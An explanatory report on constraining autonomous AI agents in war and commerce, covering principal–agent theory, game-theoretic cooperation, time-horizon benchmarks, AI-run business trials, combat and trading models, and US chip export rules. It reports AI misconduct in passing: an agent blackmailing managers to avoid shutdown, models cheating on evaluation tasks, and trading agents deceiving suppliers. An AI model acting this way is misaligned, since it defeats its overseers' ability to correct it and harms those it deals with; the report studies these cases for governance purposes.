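# Legal and economic constraints on autonomous AI systems in war and markets

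## What is to be constrained, and by what means

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out actions with little human direction. Agents can trade shares, set prices, write software, advise commanders and steer weapons. Legal and economic constraints are the rules, penalties and market conditions that limit what agents and their users can do to others. These constraints are especially hard to maintain in war and commerce, because agents there face opponents who respond to their moves. Societies have also long restrained powerful actors in both fields, including states and firms, without first making them good.

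Computer scientists define agents in many ways. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) compares seven definitions and draws out four properties: autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction; efficacy, how far the system can change its surroundings; the complexity of its goals; and generality, the range of tasks it can take on. All four come in degrees, and none requires a mind like a person's.

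A *strategically capable agent* can also pursue a goal over many steps while anticipating how others will respond. For example, it might cut a price today because it predicts that a rival will leave the market next month. Speed alone is not enough, so a program that only sorts invoices does not qualify, however fast it runs. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for, such as a defence ministry, an investment fund or a shopkeeper.

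### How planning becomes power

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) describes the usual design of an AI agent. A language model, trained on large amounts of text, breaks a task into smaller ones, stores and retrieves the information it needs, and uses outside software, which can include a search engine, a company's private data or a payment service. A plan has no effect until it is carried out, so the agent's power depends on what it can access or influence: weapons, money, information, and people who act on its advice.

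Suppose a military headquarters tells an AI agent to keep a supply road open for a month. The agent combines drone footage with intercepted radio traffic and predicts that the enemy will move its ambushes to a bridge once patrols cover the mountain pass. It proposes a feint at the pass and a strike at the bridge. If the agent controls armed drones, it can carry out part of this plan without anyone's consent. The rest goes through staff officers, who have twenty minutes to decide and no better source of information.

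Those officers are an easily underrated source of the agent's power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reviews the evidence on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system, and they were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Checking a suggestion is much harder for an officer in a battle, so the effect could well be larger there, though the experiment does not establish that.

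Kolt gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent might study demand, order stock, watch how competitors react to its prices, and put the profit into advertising or more stock. Each purchase gives it more options. The instruction does not specify which goods it may sell, which customers it may target or what it may tell them. How much an agent gains from planning better than its rivals is disputed, and some computer scientists expect diminishing returns.

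### Obedience, error and misalignment

Suppose the headquarters' agent directs a strike that destroys a convoy of ambulances. The commander may have wanted the ambulances destroyed, in which case the agent served its principal's harmful aim. The agent may have classified them as fuel trucks by mistake. Or training may have left the agent with a goal that nobody chose, such as a high count of vehicles destroyed, and ambulances were an easy way to raise it. In that case the agent is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or principals do not want.

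*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, draws much the same distinctions. It separates misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI system is the adversary, and from mistakes, which happen without an adversary because the world is complicated. Its example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. A fourth category, structural risks, covers harms that arise between many parties when no single one is at fault. However, the paper defines misuse as use against the developer's intent, which fits war badly, because what matters there is the principal's aim and who suffers from it. An army that builds its own agent for a war of conquest and uses it as designed is not misusing it under this definition.

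Developers can produce a misaligned system without meaning any harm. They may reward a poor stand-in for the real goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at getting them right. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

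An agent that goes to the wrong corner to collect a coin is harmless. The worry about more capable agents also rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that money, influence and continued operation help with almost any goal, so an agent that plans well will tend to seek them whatever its final goal. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a staged test in which an agent with access to a company's email found that managers planned to shut it down, reasoned that it could not advance its assigned objective while offline, and turned to blackmail.

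In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the thesis against two objections. The first is that extreme power rarely serves a goal better than moderate power does, once the agent accounts for the difficulty of getting it. They answer that more power keeps helping with open-ended goals, and that a sufficiently superior agent may gain it with little difficulty. The second is that training may produce a bundle of habits rather than a consistent pursuer of goals. They answer that planning is too useful for a highly capable system to lack, and that the habits training reinforces because they lead to success can include grabbing resources. They call the argument credible but do not claim to have established it.

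The experimental evidence is also thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of traits such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, and it covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which are much less capable than today's. Anyone setting constraints now has reason to plan for misaligned agents but cannot say how common they will be.

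Which remedies can work depends on the cause of the harm. Tests before use can catch many errors, but they reveal little about a harmful principal, whose agent may pass every test. They may also give misleading results for a misaligned agent, since models now distinguish tests from real use more often, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A remedy for one cause can also make another worse. An agent that does exactly what its principal wants is no longer misaligned, but it is more useful to a principal who wants something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that, for this reason, many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

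### The principal–agent problem

Anyone who hires help faces what economists call the principal–agent problem. The helper knows things the employer does not, has some freedom in how to do the work, and may have different goals. Watching every move would solve the problem, but it could take the employer as much effort as doing the job alone. Kolt treats the alignment of AI agents as a new form of this problem.

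He finds that familiar problems also arise with AI agents. A user cannot easily tell before a task whether an agent is fit for it, or afterwards whether the agent did it honestly. The user's instructions are always incomplete, and the agent may hand work to other agents that the user never chose. An agent running a shop may make a profit, which is easy to measure, through dubious practices that are hard to measure.

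The usual remedies are pay, supervision and punishment. A bonus motivates a salesman because he wants money, but it may not change how a program does its task. Human supervisors work more slowly than AI agents, and Kolt finds it unclear how anyone would fine or shame an AI agent. However, an agent that anticipates responses to its actions will take a penalty into account if the penalty interferes with its goal. A trading agent could therefore respond to the threat of a closed account without caring about money itself. Testing is needed to establish whether a given agent does this.

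The word "agent" has a narrower meaning in law. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not at present a legal agent. Legal responsibility therefore falls on a person or company rather than on the program. This adds a second principal–agent problem. The shopkeeper has to control the agent, but the public also has to control the shopkeeper, who may be happy with what the agent does to others.

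### Physical, legal and economic constraints

A physical constraint makes a harmful act impossible because the agent lacks the chips to run on, the network connection, or the electrical link to the launcher. A legal constraint gives someone the authority to stop or punish the agent or its principal. For example, a regulator can withdraw a licence, a court can award damages, and a military lawyer can refuse to approve a weapon. An economic constraint makes the harmful act unprofitable because customers leave, lenders ask for more security, or partners withdraw.

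Measures often combine physical, legal and economic limits. An export ban on chips is a law with a physical effect, and a fine is a law with an economic one. It still helps to ask what each measure needs to be effective. A physical limit, such as a missing cable, works regardless of what anyone wants. A legal limit needs an authority that is able and willing to act, which is hard to find when the principal is a state at war. An economic limit needs a principal or an agent with something to lose.

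Constraints also act at different points. Barak and Edelman distinguish prevention, deterrence and alignment in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. Locks on doors prevent burglary. The penal system deters crime by making the punishment outweigh the gain, and the threat of mutual destruction deterred nuclear war between Russia and the United States. Parents attempt alignment when they raise children not to want to steal. Physical constraints prevent, and economic constraints mainly deter. Law does both, since a licensing office prevents and a criminal court mostly deters.

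Barak and Edelman observe that research on loss of control has concentrated on alignment because researchers expect future systems to be too powerful for prevention or deterrence to work. They doubt this, and point out that better safeguards also stop malicious people. This is a strong practical argument for prevention. Safeguards that hold would protect the ambushed convoy whether the cause of the attack was the commander, a faulty classifier or a misaligned goal. Deterrence works in fewer cases. It can restrain a commander who fears a trial and make a developer more careful, but no threat stops an agent from confusing an ambulance with a fuel truck.

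### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Courts deter people within a state, but rival states, and traders beyond the reach of any court, have to punish one another's breaches themselves. The standard model of their situation is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the first player's payoffs; the second player's are the mirror image.

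| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| First player defects | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

The game is a dilemma because T > R > P > S. Defecting brings a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Two states that agree to limit a weapon are in this position if each would most like to build it while the other abstains. A buyer and a seller who must send the money and the goods at the same moment are in the same position.

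Repetition changes the result, but only if nobody knows which round is the last. In a known last round, both players defect because they have no future cooperation to protect. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People seldom behave this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in long games of fixed length they play much as they do when the end is uncertain, except in the final few rounds. Several explanations appeal to limits on human reasoning, so an agent without those limits might be less cooperative.

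Now let the game go on indefinitely. The *discount factor*, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much a player values the next round compared with this one. It can equally stand for the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose both players follow the strategy called "grim": cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. Steady cooperation is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ).

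A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + δP/(1−δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ). Multiplying through by (1−δ) and rearranging gives the threshold:

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With the payoffs in the table, this is (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5. At 0.5, cooperation and defection are each worth 6. At 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and defection 9. At 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4.

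Economists call this threshold the critical discount factor. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) notes that theorists use changes in it to predict when people will cooperate. If a new weapon raises the prize for cheating, T, from 5 to 6, the threshold rises to 0.6. If a court instead takes 1 from anyone who cheats a cooperating partner, T drops from 5 to 4 and the threshold falls to a third. The formula assumes that each player sees the other's move after every round. If T is 5 and a breach stays hidden for two rounds, δ² has to reach 0.5, so δ itself must be about 0.71.

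Passing the threshold makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Permanent mutual defection remains stable at any discount factor, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. Grim is also a dangerous rule, since one misread radar track would permanently end the peace. A more forgiving strategy, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran.

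The inequality also applies no matter who benefits. Two sellers who both keep their prices high each collect R, a seller who undercuts the other collects T, and a price war leaves both with P. Their customers are not players, so the calculation leaves out their losses. Whatever helps a treaty or a trading relationship last therefore helps a cartel too. For example, if a government makes every shop publish its prices so that buyers can compare them, each seller can also see at once when a rival has cut its price.

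## Estimating how much power better strategy brings

How strict a constraint has to be depends partly on how much an agent gains by planning better than everyone around it. If a superior planner can win wars and take over markets from a small start, even a modest budget or a few weapons may be too much to give it. If uncertainty, scarce resources and opponents with good software of their own soon limit what better planning can achieve, ordinary rules and rivals will restrain the agent much of the time.

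### Barak and Edelman's argument

Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that better strategy would bring modest gains in power. They grant that AI systems will outperform people in many fields, and even that some system may pursue goals over years. But they object to the usual picture of a person facing a machine alone, as in chess, because people who defend a company or a country can use machines too. So the relevant contest is between a long-term AI system and people who have short-term AI systems to help them.

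A short-term goal, in their sense, has a result that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a piece of software, or a mix of shares that should do well next week. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has tried it. They argue that AI systems could take control from humanity only if systems with long-term goals were so much more useful in several key fields that anyone who relied on systems with short-term goals fell badly behind.

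Barak and Edelman doubt this mainly because the world is chaotic, in the loose sense that small uncertainties grow into large ones. Big computers greatly improve weather forecasts for the next few days, but the advantage shrinks further ahead, until the best model does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They expect the same in business and politics, where the outcome depends on many people who are hard to predict.

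The limit on forecasting can be severe. Suppose an agent's error in forecasting a rival's sales doubles every month. Halving the initial error lets the agent forecast one month further ahead, so making its starting information a thousand times more accurate gains it only about ten months, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But in many markets, a ten-month lead over a rival with the less accurate information would be plenty, so the limit on how far anyone can forecast does not show that forecasting a little further than others has little value.

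Long plans are also hard to learn. If every step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent finishes a 100-step plan 37% of the time but a 1,000-step plan only about once in 23,000 attempts. An agent rewarded only at the end of such a long plan would almost never receive a reward to learn from. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try again, which a company cannot do.

Barak and Edelman then imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the board could check whether the share rose. An AI chief executive would be worth having only if its strategies were too complex to explain, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves can justify. The board would have to follow it blindly, and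 one unforeseen event could ruin the plan. They conclude that an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

One of their premises is now out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, had very limited success outside games and similarly simple settings. It has since driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But software can check the answers in both fields, so this progress still fits their view that AI would advance fastest on work that someone can grade.

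### Cognitive scores and earnings in Sweden

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army entrance test scores that Dal Bó and colleagues compiled for men in elite occupations. The tests are scored from 1 to 9, with an average of 5.

| Occupation | Mean cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
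| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |

The heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would score in the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average, when in fact they score far lower.

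The figures show that boards and voters choose leaders for other things besides test scores, but not what a higher score would do for a given chief executive. Among chief executives, the average score rises with firm size, from 5.8 to 6.7, which suggests that the skill has some value in the job. High pay does not settle this either, because a slightly better decision is worth far more in a firm of 10,000 people than in a doctor's surgery. The table also compares only Swedish men, so it does not cover abilities an AI system might have, such as reading a million documents overnight or running as a thousand copies.

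### Speed, copies and delegation

Critics can accept that chaos limits forecasting and still expect AI systems to gain a lot of power, partly because the systems are fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that can revise its prices every minute has little need for a forecast of next year, because it can respond to a surprise before a competitor's managers have met to discuss it.

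A firm can also run as many copies of a good agent as its supply of chips allows. Long Yue (2026), in a Wallstreetcn article on OpenAI's internal figures, reports that by mid-August agents in the company's research division did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. The people on the other side can also run copies of their short-term systems, so copying alone does not refute Barak and Edelman. But copies that share one goal and one set of records might coordinate better than a human organisation, which loses time to rivalry, meetings and misunderstanding. They would also share blind spots, so an opponent who fooled one copy could fool the others in the same way.

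Barak and Edelman's whole argument depends on a partnership between people and short-term AI, which competition may break up. They give an example in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since the program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the programs no longer needed human help. Similarly, if getting a manager's approval takes an hour and a firm's rivals have stopped asking for it, the firm will be tempted to stop too. Its AI agent would then gain authority one decision at a time, without having to outwit anyone.

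Another difficulty, raised by a reader of the essay, is that an AI system needs to find only one strategy that beats people, while the essay's title implies that there are none. The system may not even need such a strategy. An agent that bargains a little harder, wastes a little less and never gets tired can grow rich through thousands of small gains, each of which pays off within days. Barak and Edelman conclude that no single system will dominate all others, which could be true even if an agent captured one market or won one campaign.

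The reply about delegation is the hardest of these to answer, because it depends on what managers and commanders choose to do and would hold even if better planning brought only small gains. The other replies depend on how well agents perform over long periods, which researchers have begun to measure.

### Performance on long tasks

METR introduced its main measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers pay skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the time the professionals took. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent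 runs.

This horizon has grown very quickly, doubling every four months according to Newsroom America. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

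The test has too few long tasks to measure recent models well. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cheating also makes the results harder to interpret. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. METR did not vouch for any of its three estimates of the model's horizon, which were about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

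The kind of task matters more than its length when estimating strategic power. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR (2026) points out that most work that takes people months requires collaboration, so a three-year time horizon on its tasks might not mean that an agent can do what a team does in three years. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically.

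In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful, Newsroom America reports, and models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research institute, got a similar result when it tested six leading models on its own office work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

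AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in one area.

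Agents appear to do much worse when the required success rate is higher. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success. Extrapolating METR's trend gives 26.7 hours for September 2026, which Naam puts at 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from inside Google (about 9 minutes). The comparison is rough, since the 26.7 hours come from a general index of capability and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. Still, reliability matters a great deal in a plan whose steps depend on one another. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes 20 such steps about 1% of the time, unless it notices and repairs its failures. At 99% per step, it completes them about 82% of the time.

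So far this evidence supports Barak and Edelman's view of where AI is strongest, since agents have advanced fastest on work that someone can check and remain weaker at deciding what is worth doing. The evidence gives less support to the idea that long plans will stay out of reach, because the length of tasks agents can handle has kept doubling and nobody has yet found a limit.

### AI systems that run businesses

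Running a business is a closer test of strategy, since the agent has to deal with suppliers, customers and rivals whose goals differ from its own. Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents in commerce, built the simulation *Vending-Bench 2* as such a test. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its spot. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

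OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best score has risen by about $822 a month in a nearly straight line, whereas METR's horizons have grown exponentially. The linear growth could be a sign of diminishing returns, but it may also partly reflect the limit on how many drinks one vending machine can sell. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep working at the same rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. These habits don't require brilliant strategy, and they look much more like the thousands of small gains that critics of the essay worry about.

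Some of those gains came from dishonesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) tested three newer models in the simulation, first alone and then competing at the same location. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four contests. The models did not collude, but all three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. A newer model is not always a better trader, since Opus 5.5 earned $9,235 while the older Opus 5 earned $11,182.

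AI agents have done worse at running real businesses. In 2025 Anthropic's Project Vend put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in the company's office, where it sold some goods at a loss and let employees talk it into discounts. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later manipulated an AI-run vending machine into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt. The same report describes a shop run by an AI agent in San Francisco in September 2026, which had no customers and mounting losses. An agent did better with a café in Stockholm, where Andon Labs gave it the lease, a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported brisk early trade, though people may visit an AI-run café once out of curiosity.

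The most demanding trial so far is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which the company published in December 2026. Three leading models each founded five real businesses. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The models could create other agents to help, but they could not send unsolicited offers or get help from people.

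| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money. The winner placed first by spending very little, including only $65 per business on advertising. Few human founders would turn a profit in 77 hours either, and the trial had none for comparison, so it is weak evidence of how these models would do over a year. The losses are evidence against the fear that an agent with a bank account can already multiply its money at will, but simulated results have improved so fast that a regulator could not rely on that evidence for long.

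### Numbers and skill in battle

Simple models can put a price on skill where experiments are impossible. The engineer Frederick Lanchester published one for combat in 1916. Let A and B be the numbers of fighting units on two sides, and let a and b be their effectiveness, meaning the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units. Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

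The quantity aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle because its rate of change is −2abAB + 2abAB = 0. The side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers therefore wins, which is why the result is called Lanchester's square law. If A has 1,000 drones and B has 500, B's drones must be more than four times as effective as A's for B to win. If the drones are equally effective, A destroys all 500 and has √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, left. An AI system that made B's drones 50% more effective than A's would let B beat a force at most about 22% larger than its own, since √1.5 is about 1.22.

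A clever plan can still help by changing which forces fight each other. Suppose B lures the enemy into two separate groups of 500 and fights one after the other. The sum of the squares is now 2 × 500², half of what it was, so B needs only twice the enemy's effectiveness. If B can split the enemy into four groups of 250, equal effectiveness is enough for a draw. The feint at the mountain pass in the earlier supply-road example works this way. The law does not determine how often an agent could do this against a commander with good software and reconnaissance.

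The law also assumes that every unit can see and hit every enemy. When units fire blindly into an area, or fight one against one, strength grows only in proportion to numbers, and a side outnumbered two to one needs only twice the effectiveness to match its enemy. The equations leave out terrain, supplies, reinforcements and morale, and real armies usually retreat or surrender long before the last unit falls. The equations also don't cover an agent that cuts the enemy's communications or persuades an ally to change sides. Where the law holds, it gives a reason to limit the number of weapons under an agent's control. Halving that number cuts the agent's fighting strength to a quarter, so the agent would have to become four times as effective to compensate.

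### The cost of trading on a good forecast

A trader who knows that a share will rise has to buy it, and buying pushes up the price. Researchers have found across many markets that the cost of a large order follows a square-root law:

cost ≈ volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume).

Volatility here is the size of a typical daily price move. Suppose a stock has a volatility of 2% and daily trading of $100 million, and an agent correctly predicts that its price will rise by 0.5%. The agent's own purchases raise the price by 2% × √(fraction of daily volume), which reaches 0.5% when the fraction is 0.25², or 6.25%. The agent's advantage is therefore gone after it buys $6.25 million of the stock.

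The agent would stop well before that point. Its profit is the order size times the difference between the forecast gain and the cost, and this is largest when the order is about 2.8% of volume. An order of that size earns only about $4,600, but profit rises steeply with skill. An agent that foresees a rise of 1% can trade four times as much before its advantage is gone, and its largest possible profit is eight times as high, about $37,000. If the agent had the smaller advantage in 1,000 such shares on each of 250 trading days, it would earn more than $1.1 billion a year. No real trader could count on that, because good forecasts tend to overlap and rivals copy whatever works, but it shows that a limit on the profit from one trade does not limit a trader's total profit.

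The calculation sets the formula's constant at 1, but the true value differs between markets. With a constant of 0.5, the agent could trade 25% of daily volume before its profit fell to zero. The law describes large orders that a trader spreads over hours or days in a normal market. It doesn't hold for tiny orders, where fixed costs matter more, or in a panic, when buyers disappear and a modest sale can lower the price sharply. It also applies only to an agent that profits by predicting prices. An agent that spreads false news, collects fees or buys whole companies faces other limits, and its profits may depend little on daily trading volume.

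## Limiting computing power, machines and physical access

Even an agent that plans well needs chips, electricity, and machines or people to carry out its plans. Whoever controls these can stop the agent by withholding them, without understanding its reasoning or knowing whether it is misaligned. Withholding works best where a few suppliers control something that takes years to build. It does little good when the supplier is also the agent's principal and approves of the results.

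### Chips and electricity

Few industries are as concentrated as AI chipmaking. Nvidia, Google, AMD and a few other companies design the chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

Analysts count computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Each of the top American cloud companies owned more.

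The gap in production is even wider. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a forecast that in 2026 the United States would produce computing power equal to 6.89 million of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, while Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, separately estimated that the United States would produce 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China that year, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling.

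Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Electricity supply is harder to expand, because new power lines and power stations take years to build. The world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder, roughly twice what New York City uses. At about 700 watts per H100-equivalent, a cluster of 100,000 needs some 70 megawatts, as much as 50,000 American homes. Such a site is hard to hide, and a utility can refuse to connect it.

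A few companies and governments have a great deal of control over who can train and run large models. But several of those companies also build the most capable agents. A misaligned agent inside one of them would already be running on one of the world's largest stocks of chips, and an export ban would not limit its access to them.

### Robots, weapons and people

A trading agent needs little more than a server and an account, but an agent that makes goods or holds territory needs machines. The supply of most machines grows far more slowly than the supply of chips. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China, and the yearly figure had barely changed since 2021. Most robots are bolted to a factory floor and do one job, so an agent that took over a car plant would need new tools, engineers, and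 parts from hundreds of suppliers before it could make missiles there.

Weapons vary much more in how easily governments can track them. Ukraine's factories made around two million drones in 2024, up from a few thousand two years earlier, many of them with Chinese parts. Lockheed Martin delivered only about 600 interceptors for the Patriot air defence system in 2025. Governments can track missiles because few companies make them and few armies own them. Cheap drones are a harder problem because a workshop can assemble them from hobby parts, and because numbers count heavily in battle under Lanchester's law.

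People are the most plentiful resource and the hardest to ration. An agent with money can hire a courier or an electrician online, and neither needs to know who the employer is. But needing people also constrains the agent, because chips fail, pumps leak and drones need new batteries. Without any human help, it would gradually lose its hardware. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, supposes that an AI system able to threaten humanity's survival might function without human maintainers. No existing robot workforce could maintain a data centre and its power supply.

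### How a chip export licence works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts US exports of advanced chips. It measures chips mainly by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

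Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security considers chip sales to China case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a set limit. The bureau previously presumed that it would refuse these sales.

An exporter that wants to sell H200s to a company in Beijing must tell BIS how fast the chips are and how many it has sold in the United States, and certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. Its total shipments of that chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its American sales. The buyer must have security measures and check the identity of anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places. Before the chips leave, an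 independent American laboratory tests a sample to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter stated. BIS and other agencies then decide whether to approve the sale.

This procedure limits the power of the chips China can get more strictly than their number. If American customers bought a million H200s, the 50% cap would allow 500,000 to go to China, and the allowance would rise with American demand. More powerful chips such as the B300 still face a presumption of denial.

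### Rented computing power and identity checks

A company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country, which American law allowed for years. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore use chips in Malaysia that they could not have imported. BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May that selling the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country also required a licence.

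A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also applies if a data centre bought its chips for permitted customers and later switches to restricted ones. Data centres that already served restricted customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

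Twelve million TPP is the capacity of about 760 H200s. That is less than 1% of a cluster of 100,000, but it would be enough to run many copies of an agent. A company could also run many separate agents on smaller amounts of computing power rented from several unconnected data centres, though this would be a poor way to train one large model.

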